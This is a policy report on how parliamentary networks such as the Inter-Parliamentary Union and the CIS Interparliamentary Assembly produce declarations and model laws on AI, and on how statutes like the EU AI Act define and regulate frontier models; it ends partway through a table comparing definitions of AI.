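# Parliamentary networks and model legislation for frontier AI regulation

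## What a model law is and how it becomes national law

A model law is a complete but non-binding legislative text written for several legislatures to adopt or adapt. Some model laws come from parliamentary networks, which are standing bodies through which legislators or whole parliaments from several countries work together. In recent years such networks have written model laws on artificial intelligence, and campaign groups have begun to give draft bills directly to legislators.

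Many parliaments could use a model law on AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a running tracker, listed action in 68 countries by May 2026, much of it about deepfakes, children's safety or AI in public offices. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, is harder for one parliament to regulate alone, which makes a shared text attractive. A few companies build these models and offer them across borders, so a country with strict rules still has to deal with models trained under weaker ones.

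### How a statute can identify frontier AI

The term "frontier AI" entered policy debate in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applied it to highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and used for many purposes) whose abilities could endanger public safety. The British government organized its AI Safety Summit that year around the same term, while the European Union's lawmakers settled on "general-purpose AI", according to the literature review *Concepts in advanced AI governance*. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, defines frontier models more simply as the most advanced models at a given time. This definition is more useful for comparing laws because it leaves open which risks matter. Some bills target future superintelligence, roughly AI that surpasses humans at most tasks, though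 each bill defines it differently.

"The most advanced at a given time" doesn't work as a statutory definition, because a company has to know whether the law applies to it. Most drafters have therefore turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The legal paper *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that compute is suitable because developers can measure it, regulators can verify it, and both can estimate it before training starts. The paper also notes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so it can be a poor measure of what legislators cared about.

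A fixed compute threshold can quickly go out of date. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set one at 10^26 operations of training compute, which no model on the market had then crossed. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold also misses models that it should cover, because developers can distil a small model from a large one and keep much of its ability with a fraction of the compute, and because newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question.

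Drafters can replace or supplement a compute threshold with a capability test. An early version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and those likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The final version dropped the performance test and added a minimum cost of $100 million, which would have narrowed the category as computing got cheaper. Alternatively, the legislature can let a regulator change the threshold. Biden's order did something similar within the executive branch by requiring the Commerce Department to write and update the technical definition, with 10^26 operations as a placeholder until then.

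### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act combines a numerical threshold, a capability test and a regulator with power to change the threshold. The European Commission's first proposal, in 2021, did not mention generative AI, which policymakers were not yet considering, according to Bar-Siman-Tov (2025) in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of member governments and the European Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, and the Act was published in July 2024.

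EU law divides general-purpose AI models into two tiers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Some models that meet these criteria are excluded and some that don't are included, because the deciding factor is whether the model can do a wide range of tasks. The upper tier is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", EU law's closest equivalent to frontier AI. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, this tier covers models with "high impact capabilities", which regulators presume a model has once its training passes 10^25 operations. In a count made when Google's video model Veo 2 was recent, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated to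 be at or over that threshold.

A provider can challenge the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the same notice that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of users.

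Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models escape some of this paperwork, but only in the lower tier. For the upper tier, *Article 55* adds duties aimed at systemic risk, which the Act ties to a model's reach or to foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers must:

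- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

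Many companies show compliance by following a Code of Practice, under which they write a "Safety and Security Framework". This is a type of safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes how it tests for and limits severe risks from its models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) discusses who inside a company must oversee, own, monitor and audit those risks. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing revised in October 2026, only formal European standards bring a legal presumption of compliance, so following the Code does not. The Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models when the briefing was revised.

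Article 51 of the EU AI Act obliges the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when technology makes that necessary. A parliament elsewhere can easily copy the threshold, but it would also need an office that can measure models, hear a provider's objections and revise the figure. Without such an office, a model law will become outdated quickly, though setting up the office would be demanding for a small state.

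### What sets a model law apart

The usual definition of a model law comes from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which has written model laws since the 1980s. It defines one as a text recommended to states for enactment as part of their national law. UNCITRAL (2007) contrasts this with a convention, or treaty, which a state joins by depositing an instrument of ratification, the formal step by which it binds itself. A convention takes effect only when enough states have done so (ten for UNCITRAL's convention on the sale of goods, three for its convention on electronic communications), and states that join have little room to vary its terms. The AI Act is not a model law, since it binds companies in all 27 EU member states directly. It can do so because those states ratified treaties that give EU regulations that force.

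UNCITRAL describes a model law as a "suggested pattern for law-makers" from which states may depart. Negotiators find it easier to agree on the text because states don't ratify it and can change it. They can also finish it at an ordinary annual session without calling a diplomatic conference. However, nobody can be sure how similar the resulting laws will be.

Resolutions and summit declarations are also non-binding; Schwarcz (2020) lists both among the common examples of "soft law". But they only state aims, so a legislator could not introduce one as a bill. Guidelines come closer to legislation, but legislators still have to draft the law themselves. For example, Gutiérrez (2026), a UNESCO brief for parliamentarians in *Governing AI*, sets out nine approaches to regulating AI, from bare principles to liability rules, that legislators can choose from and combine.

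Countries also copy foreign statutes directly. The Inter-Parliamentary Union credits the EU's AI Act with influencing legislation in Morocco, Peru and Türkiye, and describes Brazil's main AI bill as inspired by it. No network adopted a text for these countries to use, and their legislators or officials took what suited them from the Act. Influence can be hard to trace, as in Peru, where Gutiérrez cites a 2023 law as an example of UNESCO's ethical principles at work. The EU and UNESCO may both have had an influence there. Shared wording, or a sponsor who names the source, is much better evidence of a model law's influence than a general resemblance, which is weak evidence.

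### Four kinds of network

Scholars count from 40 to 100 international parliamentary institutions, depending on the definition (Cofelice, 2019, *Parliamentary Institutions in Regional and International Governance*). Four kinds of these institutions matter for model laws.

- Unions of whole parliaments, such as the Inter-Parliamentary Union, which dates from 1889 and issues declarations on AI but has written no bill.
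- Regional assemblies with a treaty behind them, such as the Latin American and Caribbean Parliament, which began in 1964 and which governments put on a treaty footing in 1987.
- Associations that legislators join as individuals, such as ASEAN Parliamentarians for Human Rights in Southeast Asia.
- Coalitions run by a campaign group, such as the British parliamentarians whom the organisation ControlAI has gathered behind a call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Here the standing body is the campaign group, so "network" fits loosely.

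None of these bodies can make national law. Cofelice quotes the political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter, who judged in 2004 that they "exercise little official power" and seldom have much impact even through persuasion. But in most of them, the people who vote on a text also sit in a national parliament, where they can introduce it. Direct election, which advocates of international democracy generally want, can weaken that link. Central American voters elect the Central American Parliament directly, so its members need not hold a seat in any national legislature.

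### From draft to statute

A model law has to pass through four steps, and different people control each of them.

A network's secretariat, invited experts or a campaign group's lawyers may draft the model law. Drafting is cheap and rarely fails.

The network's members adopt a model law by vote or by consensus. This is not very hard either, since a vote in favour commits nobody to anything at home. Who the members are matters more than how they decide. UNCITRAL notes that its delegations typically include government officials, academics and lawyers, so the governments that would have to put a text through their parliaments have often helped to negotiate it. Ministers usually take no part when a network of legislators adopts a model law.

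A model law needs a sponsor to introduce it in a national legislature. A bill introduced by a minister is a government bill, and in most parliamentary systems ministers control most of the legislative timetable. A bill introduced by any other legislator is a private member's bill, which usually gets little debating time and has little chance of passing. In the United States, only legislators can introduce bills, and committee chairs and party leaders decide which ones advance, although the support or opposition of a president or governor still matters a great deal.

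To become law, a bill needs a majority in each chamber of the legislature and usually the assent of a head of state or governor. Even bills with strong support can stall. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's tracker as of May 2026, Bahrain's lower chamber was still reviewing a 38-article AI law that the upper chamber had approved unanimously in April 2024, and Brazil's Chamber of Deputies was still holding hearings on a bill that the Senate had passed in December 2024. Government bills can also fail, as Canada's AI and Data Act did when it never got out of committee after ministers introduced it in June 2022. A law that does pass may take effect some time after it is enacted.

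Most model laws stop after the second step because no one has a duty to carry out the third. Those that find a sponsor tend to stop before the fourth. Uptake, meaning what national legislatures do with a model law, therefore includes lesser degrees of success than enactment, such as introducing the text, copying some of its clauses or citing it in debate.

### Without a treaty and without a government

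The cases that follow test whether a shared text on frontier AI can complete all four steps in more than one country without a treaty or an executive mandate.

"Without a treaty" means that no treaty the country has ratified requires it to legislate. The treaty that founded a regional assembly counts as such a requirement only if it obliges member states to enact what the assembly adopts.

"Without an executive mandate" means that a rule has no government sponsor and is not set by an executive order or similar instruction. Biden's 2023 executive order was such a mandate, as were China's interim measures on generative AI, which government agencies issued jointly that year without a new act of the legislature. The executive can also oppose legislation. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that, according to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws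 in court and called for a federal framework that would preempt, or displace, state law.

Some cases are borderline. A governor who signs a bill that legislators wrote and carried has consented to it but has not sponsored it. If ministers take over a private member's bill and give it government time, the bill then has a government sponsor, and its passage is weak evidence of what legislators can do alone.

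## The Inter-Parliamentary Union: declarations but no bill

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) is the world's broadest parliamentary network. In December 2025 it had 183 national parliaments and 15 regional parliamentary bodies as members, according to its *Global legislators call for AI guardrails* (2025). Besides a March 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, its work on AI has produced three main texts: a resolution of the full Assembly, a conference declaration and a committee motion. All three urge parliaments to act, but none is a bill.

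### How the IPU adopts a resolution

A standing committee of legislators from the member parliaments chooses the subject of an IPU resolution and appoints some of its members as rapporteurs to draft it. National delegations submit amendments by a deadline, the committee considers them at the next Assembly, and the full Assembly votes on the result. In its statutes, the IPU asks members to put resolutions before their own parliaments and to report on what followed, but it cannot penalize a parliament that does neither.

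The IPU's AI resolution of October 2024 took a year to produce. By the IPU's account, delegates at the October 2023 Assembly in Angola opened a debate on the need for more dialogue about AI. Online workshops followed in early 2024. Denis Naughten, an Irish legislator who chaired the IPU's working group on science and technology, said on the Science4Parliament Podcast that the resolution was meant to encourage legislators to consider the social and ethical effects of AI and what they should know when legislating. The resolution was therefore intended from the start to inform lawmakers and leave the drafting of laws to them.

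The Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights had a draft ready for the Assembly in Geneva in October 2024. Delegations from 26 parliaments proposed amendments, and three days before the opening the secretariat compiled them in the IPU's *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024). The proposals included changes to each of the first eight paragraphs of the preamble, which contains no commitments.

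Some of the disputes were about who should make the rules. The draft expressed concern at the lack of comprehensive AI legislation. Germany wanted it to express concern at the lack of a "globally agreed upon" framework instead. Nicaragua wanted to replace the concern with a reference to the need for each parliament to legislate, and to add a phrase about respecting each state's sovereignty. Azerbaijan wanted only to note the lack of legislation.

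Other amendments were about who was to blame. Sweden proposed adding "totalitarian states" to a passage expressing alarm at lobbying by big technology companies, South Korea proposed limiting the charge to "certain" companies, and India proposed replacing it with a line about companies working together on safe AI. Delegations also disagreed about whom AI harms most. The draft named women and girls, but Argentina preferred "vulnerable individuals", and the Philippines wanted to add non-binary people and those from different cultures.

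The Assembly nevertheless adopted the resolution unanimously, according to the IPU's 2025 conference report, *The role of parliaments in shaping our digital future*. In a concept note for a follow-up session in April 2025, the IPU (2025) summarized the resolution as a call for regulation that balances innovation with safeguards, parliamentary oversight and international cooperation. Delegations that disagree about sovereignty and corporate lobbying can all vote for such a call. A bill would also have needed an agreed definition of the systems it covers, a regulator and a scale of penalties.

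### The Kuala Lumpur Declaration

More than 200 legislators and parliamentary staff from 65 countries agreed on the second text, the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025), at a conference in Malaysia from 28 to 30 November 2025. The Malaysian parliament, the IPU, the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) hosted the conference. The declaration does not carry the formal weight of an Assembly vote because the participants spoke in their own names and some came from devolved legislatures.

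It has 13 recommendations. Six are about parliaments' own abilities: assessing how ready they are for AI, training members and staff, finding outside experts, using AI responsibly in parliamentary work, exchanging experience, and helping design a shared software platform. Three are about oversight, including stronger committees, scrutiny of national AI strategies, and inquiries into gender bias. Two encourage national dialogues on AI and participation in international ones.

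Only two of the recommendations come close to lawmaking. The participants advised parliaments to bring political parties together to agree on rules, "where appropriate" through regulation, for AI in political life, including election campaigns and simulated images of politicians. They also advised parliaments to review existing law on data protection, privacy, discrimination and cybersecurity and identify what needs strengthening. A parliament could fully carry out both recommendations without addressing frontier AI.

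In the declaration's most relevant sentence for frontier AI, the participants asked governments, companies and others to agree quickly on how to make AI safe and on "red lines" that AI must never cross. They did not specify any red lines or mention them in the recommendations to parliaments.

The declaration follows the pattern of a model law only in its plan for software. The shared platform is to have "a common core with nationally adaptable components", and its uses are to include help with legislative drafting.

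The participants asked all parliaments for a progress update by 1 June 2026 and asked the organizers to publish a status report by 1 August. The organizers do not appear to have published the report or any count of replies. The IPU may have received replies it has not released, but without them outsiders cannot check whether the recommendations changed anything.

Some delegations reported to their own institutions. The Parliament of Kenya has a report on the conference with recommendations by its delegation, and the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, published *Report into the Role of Parliament in Shaping the Future*. These are accounts of a visit rather than updates on the 13 recommendations. In October 2026 UNDP released *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of parliaments' concerns, early actions and need for support. UNDP presents it as a guidance note, not as the promised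 status report.

### The committee motion of April 2026

The third text is a motion that the Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights adopted on 18 April 2026, during the IPU Assembly in Istanbul. In the IPU's *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), the committee called on member parliaments to:

- take steps to carry out the Kuala Lumpur recommendations, in line with national priorities;
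- name members and staff to take part in exchanges on AI and keep in touch with the secretariat;
- engage in regional and international work on AI governance, including at the United Nations;
- give members and staff access to independent expertise and continuous training.

The motion gave the declaration the backing of an IPU committee, which it had lacked. But the committee did not repeat the 1 June deadline, then about six weeks away, and it left each parliament to decide which areas were urgent.

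Speakers in Istanbul were more worried than this wording suggests. Aydın (2026), in *PAB 152. Genel Kurulu'nda "Yapay Zeka Konusunda Parlamenter Yetkinin Uygulanması" oturumu yapıldı*, reported that the Canadian legislator Michelle Rempel Garner described models that could now reason, correct their own mistakes and make long-term plans. She said that industry leaders still dominated the debate on regulation and questioned whether parliaments could keep up. Margareta Cederfelt, of the Swedish parliament, considered it necessary to have specialized parliamentary bodies with power to oversee AI.

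The follow-up so far has mostly been an exchange of experience. The IPU started a webinar series on 20 May 2026 to support the 13 recommendations, and its *Contrôle parlementaire en matière d'IA* (2026) summarizes the first session. Khusela Sangoni described how a South African committee had followed the drafting of a national AI policy. The government published the draft for comment in early 2026 and withdrew it after the public pointed out, among other things, that AI had written some sections. James Geoghegan described an Irish committee that has two and a half years to examine AI across all government departments. Both committees were overseeing their governments' policies. The IPU's next session was on sexual deepfakes.

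### Extreme risks and red lines

Later in 2026 the IPU turned to the most severe risks. Its *Artificial intelligence* web page lists "potential extinction-level events" among the risks that legislators must address, and the IPU has published an issue brief, *Democratic control of artificial intelligence: The role of parliaments in addressing extreme risks*. The IPU describes the brief as a guide to practical steps lawmakers can take to strengthen democratic accountability, international cooperation and public safety. It does not present the brief as a draft law or advertise any model clauses.

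The IPU had already gone further in calling for legislation, but had not drafted any. Its 2025 conference report on parliaments and the digital future recommended that parliaments enact "clear, universal, non-negotiable regulatory boundaries" for AI that clearly threatens democratic integrity, public safety or human rights. Legislators following this advice would still have to decide which systems cross those boundaries, who makes that judgement, and what happens to companies that ignore them.

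A related webinar, the IPU's *Extreme risks from AI*, dealt with red lines directly. The IPU named four areas of concern:

- offensive cyber capabilities, including risks to nuclear command and control;
- help for non-experts in making biological or chemical weapons;
- manipulation on a scale that could undermine democratic processes;
- loss of human control over highly autonomous systems.

The webinar discussed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its supporters want certain uses and capabilities of AI banned outright, and they are pressing governments to conclude a binding international agreement. The IPU argues that elected representatives should help decide the limit of acceptable risk, because this is a judgement about what a society will accept. Parliaments would also help build agreement across regions and parties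 and engage the public.

The IPU's president, Milton Dick, who is also speaker of the Australian House of Representatives, was to give the opening remarks. Two legislators on the programme had worked on legislation for advanced AI. Lori Trahan, a member of the US House of Representatives, co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of advanced AI, and Brando Benifei steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament as rapporteur. The programme also listed Greg McLean of Canada, Andrei Baciu of Romania, former Costa Rican legislator Cynthia Maritza Córdoba Serrano, Ayca Ariyoruk of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect.

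Trahan and Benifei were on the panel, so legislators from other countries could hear about legislation from people who had worked on it, and might well have taken ideas home. But the IPU's stated aim for the event was to focus attention on unacceptable risks and prompt action, and it had no common text to distribute.

### What the count of 68 countries measures

The best-known evidence that parliaments are responding to AI is the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) tracker. The IPU counted 37 countries with parliamentary action on AI in June 2025, 57 in December 2025, 67 on 25 April 2026 and 68 a month later.

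A country gets onto the list easily. The IPU includes legislative reviews, reports, resolutions, inquiries, working groups and policy discussions, so each of the following puts a country on the list:

| Country | Examples of recorded action |
|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | Legislators raised a formal question about AI in a plenary session and the minister explained the government's strategy |
| Australia | A Senate committee held six hearings and recommended legislation on high-risk uses |
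| Chile | The Chamber of Deputies passed a general AI bill, which then went to the Senate |
| Cyprus | The House of Representatives adopted a law on AI-generated deepfakes |

The total therefore shows how many national parliaments have visibly taken an interest in AI, not how many have passed a law on it, let alone one on frontier models. China, for instance, is on the list because delegates discussed AI at the annual session of its legislature.

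The growth in the total from 37 to 68 is also hard to interpret. The IPU first compiled the data in February 2025 and has added countries as it received information from their parliaments. Some of the increase must reflect new activity, since many entries describe events in 2026, but some may reflect better reporting of things parliaments had already done. The increase is even weaker evidence that IPU texts had an effect, because the IPU does not try to record why each parliament acted.

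When the IPU does name outside influences, it tends to cite other bodies' work. Its 2025 conference report credits UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the EU model with shaping Chile's bill. Both are more detailed than an IPU resolution, and the EU Act also has clauses that a drafter can copy.

### Two other worldwide networks

The OECD, an organization of mostly high-income countries, hosts a Parliamentary Group on AI, where legislators compare experience and hear from the OECD's experts. The group's work is similar to the IPU's webinars, but with a smaller core of countries. It does not draft legislation for its members to introduce.

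Unlike the Inter-Parliamentary Union, Parliamentarians for Global Action has individual legislators as members. It has long campaigned for states to ratify treaties, such as the one that set up the International Criminal Court. Parliamentarians for Global Action (2024) argued that legislators are essential to regulating AI and to countering the dangers it creates for democracy and peace. If it campaigned for an AI treaty in the same way, the natural candidate would be the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence.

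The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states and is separate from the EU. States outside Europe can also join its convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The first signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. Signing does not bind a state to the treaty's duties. The convention takes effect three months after five signatories, at least three of them Council members, have ratified it. It had not reached that number by the end of 2025.

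Ratification would not by itself produce a frontier AI law. The convention requires states to ensure that public authorities' use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It gives states more freedom in how they deal with private companies and doesn't require them to cover national security. States must also consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or ban. This is the closest the convention comes to a red line, but each state decides whether to impose one.

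For legislators, a ratification campaign has a clear advantage over an IPU declaration because it can end in a definite vote. In most countries, however, the government decides whether to sign a treaty and when to submit it to parliament, so legislators can usually do little more than press for that vote.

### Why the IPU stops at declarations

The size of the membership is part of the explanation. By October 2026 the IPU had 184 of the world's 189 national parliaments as members, with different legal traditions and very different relations with their governments. The 2024 amendments came from China, Germany, India, Iran and Russia, among others, and a text that all of them will support has to leave most of the hard choices open. Members could in principle accept a model law while disliking some of its clauses, because it binds nobody. But the IPU's procedure lets every delegation propose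 amendments to every line, and a bill has many more contentious lines than a declaration.

After a week of AI meetings in Geneva in July 2026, the IPU (2026) described parliaments' responsibility as turning international commitments into national laws, approving the budgets and holding governments and industry to account. On this view, governments agree first and parliaments legislate afterwards. But the IPU itself told an AI summit that international AI governance was "fragmented and short on binding commitments", so parliaments that wait for commitments they can turn into law could wait a long time.

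There is a reasonable case for this caution, because many parliaments have few staff who understand AI, and a ready-made bill could lead them to pass rules that they cannot enforce. At the May 2026 webinar, Ali A. Ahmed, a Kenyan legislator, asked how parliaments could avoid both legislating too early on a changing technology and waiting too long. Participants suggested starting from existing law, holding inquiries, building flexibility into new legislation and learning from others. The IPU has steered members toward choosing among approaches. *Lawmaking and oversight*, a session note from Kuala Lumpur, recommended mixing risk-based, rights-based, sectoral and liability rules, and an IPU official gave feedback on the UNESCO brief by Gutiérrez, which offers legislators a similar range of options.

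A resolution that nearly every parliament can support is also useful because it brings in countries that had little say in the EU's AI Act or in American bills. In February 2026, IPU secretary general Chungong argued in *AI is a question of power* that wealthy nations and technology companies could no longer conduct the debate among themselves. If governments do negotiate red lines, legislators who have already discussed the subject may find it easier to approve the agreement.

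The argument against declarations is that they require very little of the delegates who vote for them. A delegate can support all three texts and introduce no legislation at home, and this is hard to detect without a count of progress updates. Legislators who do want to introduce a bill have to find one elsewhere. In most parliaments they will be backbenchers with small staffs, for whom a ready-made text would be most useful.

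The IPU's work on AI inside parliaments suggests that the organisation could be more concrete. It has published guidelines for parliaments that use AI and a "maturity framework" for assessing their progress. At the May webinar, Annelie Lotriet, deputy speaker of South Africa's National Assembly, described efforts to put the framework into practice there. A parliament is thus taking up a detailed IPU text, but this kind of uptake is easy because a parliament can change its own working methods without a minister's support or a new law.

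The IPU could try something similar for legislation without asking the whole Assembly to agree. A committee or a group of willing parliaments could publish an optional model bill with alternative clauses. Members who preferred the EU's approach, or none at all, could ignore it. However, the US Congress left the IPU in the late 1990s, so no member parliament could introduce the bill in the country where many of the leading frontier AI developers are based. Other countries could still regulate the models that those developers offer in their markets.

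## The model law on AI of the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly

The Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (IPA CIS) routinely writes model laws. The Commonwealth is a loose association of former Soviet republics. The Assembly dates from 1992 and had adopted 714 model laws and other documents by April 2025 (IPA CIS, *Heads of CIS Parliaments Adopted Number of Documents at 58th Plenary Session*, 2025), or more than 20 a year. Eight parliaments took part in its work on AI: those of Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. On 18 April 2025 the plenary adopted a Model Law on Artificial Intelligence Technologies, along with model laws on radioactive waste, land valuation and obligations from betting. Unlike the IPU, the Assembly has given its members a text on AI that they could introduce as a bill.

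### How the Assembly makes a model law

IPA CIS's *Положение о разработке модельных законодательных актов и рекомендаций Межпарламентской Ассамблеи* (2023), in force while the AI law was in preparation, allowed a parliament, a CIS body, one of the Assembly's committees or an individual delegate to propose a model law. The proposer had to explain why national laws on the subject should converge and give a first assessment of the existing rules. If a committee agreed, the project went into a multi-year plan.

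The drafter submits a text to the committee. Once the committee has broadly approved it, the national parliaments have 30 days to send comments. The drafter revises the text, and the committee then passes it to the plenary, returns it for more work or drops it. Where legal systems differ, a model law may offer alternative clauses under the label "Variant", so that each parliament can choose one.

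After the vote, parliaments receive the text and are supposed to report regularly on how they have used it, or why they think it unsuitable. This duty goes back to a 1995 convention on the Assembly. However, the rules describe every model law as a recommendation, so the convention doesn't oblige any state to enact one. The IPU also asks its members for reports, but the CIS Assembly publishes a country-by-country summary of its own members' answers.

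Governments strongly influence which subjects the Assembly takes up. It adopted 32 documents in 2025 and gave priority to programmes of the CIS heads of state and government, according to its annual report, *Информация об итогах деятельности Межпарламентской Ассамблеи государств — участников СНГ в 2025 году* (2026). In May 2026 the Assembly revised its procedure for drafting model laws and recommendations, *Положение о разработке модельных законодательных актов и рекомендаций Межпарламентской Ассамблеи* (2026). Projects that those leaders' programmes call for no longer need a separate justification, and individual delegates are no longer listed among those who can propose projects.

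### From concept to adoption

The AI law grew out of an intergovernmental programme of this kind, on cooperation in innovation up to 2030. The Assembly first adopted Recommendations on regulating AI, on 14 April 2023. In *Подходы международных организаций к вопросам регулирования искусственного интеллекта*, the Russian legal scholar Andrianova (Андрианова, 2025) reports that they contain a definition of AI, eleven legal principles and eight ethical ones. Ten days after the vote, the Assembly's secretariat contracted the United Institute of Informatics Problems, a research institute of the National Academy of Sciences of Belarus, to draft a model law. Computer scientists therefore led the drafting, with lawyers from Belarusian universities and research centres on the team.

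The Assembly's committee on science and education approved the concept of the model law on 26 October 2023, with all eight parliaments represented. According to IPA CIS's *Concept of Model Law on Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2023), the aim was a common approach to regulation that would be "human-oriented" and improve the quality of life.

People outside the parliaments also helped shape the draft. IPA CIS's *Work Continues on Draft Model Law on Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024) describes a working group that met in September 2024 to discuss comments from Russia's digital ministry, experts from Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Russia, and Sberbank, a state-controlled Russian bank that also develops AI models. The Assembly stated in *Ethical Standards, Implementation in Economy, Safety of Use* (2025) that the draft took account of the parliaments' proposals, but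 it did not list them.

On 6 March 2025 the institute's deputy director, Sergei Kasanin, presented the draft and the committee approved it, according to UIIP NAS of Belarus' *The draft model law of the CIS countries "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies"* (2025). The MGIMO AI Centre (2025), part of a Moscow university, reported that two weeks later a council of digital-law experts was still stressing the need for clear concepts. The plenary adopted the law on 18 April, just under two years after the contract. The speakers of all eight parliaments, or of their upper houses, led the delegations.

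### Definitions, duties and liability

About a year before the vote, the drafters published an outline of the law, *Основные положения модельного закона «Об искусственном интеллекте»* (Ablomeiko and colleagues, 2024), which lists the titles of 63 articles in nine chapters. The titles show which subjects the law was to cover, but not how strict the rules would be. The working group was still collecting comments six months later, so the adopted articles may differ from the outline.

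The drafters defined AI as the ability of intelligent systems to perform creative functions traditionally considered human. They defined an intelligent system as one with a knowledge base, a mechanism for reaching decisions and an interface. This description fits the expert systems of earlier decades better than today's language models, which store what they have learned in the same numerical parameters that produce their answers. The law was to cover only a narrower class of software that can imitate human cognition, learn by itself and act autonomously.

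A long chapter sets out principles, including human-centredness, technical reliability, precaution, transparency and the protection of personal data. Other articles come closer to duties for identifiable people. They deal with:

- systems that states should ban, and exceptions to the bans;
- risk management for high-risk systems;
- testing and human oversight throughout a system's life;
- certification of AI systems;
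- the rights and duties of developers, funders, owners, operators and users;
- consumers' right to know that AI made a product or took a decision.

Further articles adapt the rules to sectors such as health care, construction, banking and road traffic. One sets military AI apart.

The liability articles may be the toughest. The outline includes principles of absolute liability, which normally means that the victim doesn't have to prove fault, and joint liability, under which the victim can normally claim the whole sum from any responsible party. It also includes compulsory insurance. Together, these would give someone harmed by AI a much easier claim than ordinary negligence law does. But the outline does not settle who counts as responsible, which is a difficult question when one company builds a model and another uses it. Tereschenko and Tokolov (2025), in *Model Regulation of Artificial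 Intelligence and other Advanced Technologies*, identified the division of liability among rights holders, developers and operators as a problem common to the CIS countries.

State support takes up much of the plan. *Государственное регулирование отношений в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, by the lawyer Natallia Minko, one of the drafters, sets out detailed proposals. The state would offer funding, tax breaks, public procurement, export promotion and housing for people working on innovation. Companies could test AI under relaxed rules in chosen fields such as medicine and farming. A coordination council would prepare state programmes and draft standards, while a designated agency would monitor safety and register "undesirable reactions" to AI systems, a term regulators normally use for medicines. Of Minko's proposals, this agency is the closest to what a frontier AI law would need, since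 incident records are useful for any kind of model.

### No rule aimed at frontier models

None of the 63 titles refers to general-purpose models, computing power or catastrophic risk. The drafters discussed differences between systems mostly in terms of their use: how many people a system affects, whether those people can opt out, how skilled its users are, its business model and whether it serves a critical sector. Their only technical measure was maturity, on a nine-level scale from a published idea to use in real conditions. An extremely capable model that its developer had trained but not yet released would look unimportant under these criteria.

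A state could try to regulate a frontier model under the articles on banned or high-risk systems, though the EU's lawmakers had similar categories and still added a separate chapter for general-purpose models. The Assembly's later description of its draft doesn't suggest that it added one. According to the Assembly, the version the committee approved sets out common terminology and principles and provides for state support in introducing AI into production, the economy and everyday life.

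The Assembly has shown more interest in misuse. In 2025 its committees were working on a separate model law against the use of AI and robotics for terrorism and extremism. IPA CIS (2026) reported that the Assembly's representative presented its recommendations on AI and ethical standards to other parliamentary networks at a United Nations course on the same subject in Manila in February 2026. Frontier laws also address terrorist use, but a law against it need not place any duty on the companies that train models.

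### Kazakhstan's AI law

Kazakhstan is the strongest candidate for uptake of the model law. Its president signed an AI law on 17 November 2025, seven months after the Assembly's vote, and it took effect on 18 January 2026 (PwC, *Президент подписал Закон «Об искусственном интеллекте»*, 2025). *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) calls it the first specialized AI act in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc of five former Soviet states.

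IPA CIS says the model law directly influenced Kazakhstan's legislation, providing a common approach to terminology and principles such as human well-being, transparency, explainability, safety and human control. This influence is easiest to check in the definition of AI, because there are several versions to compare.

| Text | Definition of AI |
|---|---|
| Assembly's Recommendations, April 2023 | A set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions, including self-learning and finding solutions without a preset algorithm, and achieve results on specific tasks comparable to those of human intellectual activity |
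| Outline of the model law, March 2024 | The ability of intelligent systems to perform creative functions traditionally considered human |
| A Kazakh draft, undated | An information and communication technology that can imitate or exceed human cognitive functions in order to perform intellectual tasks |
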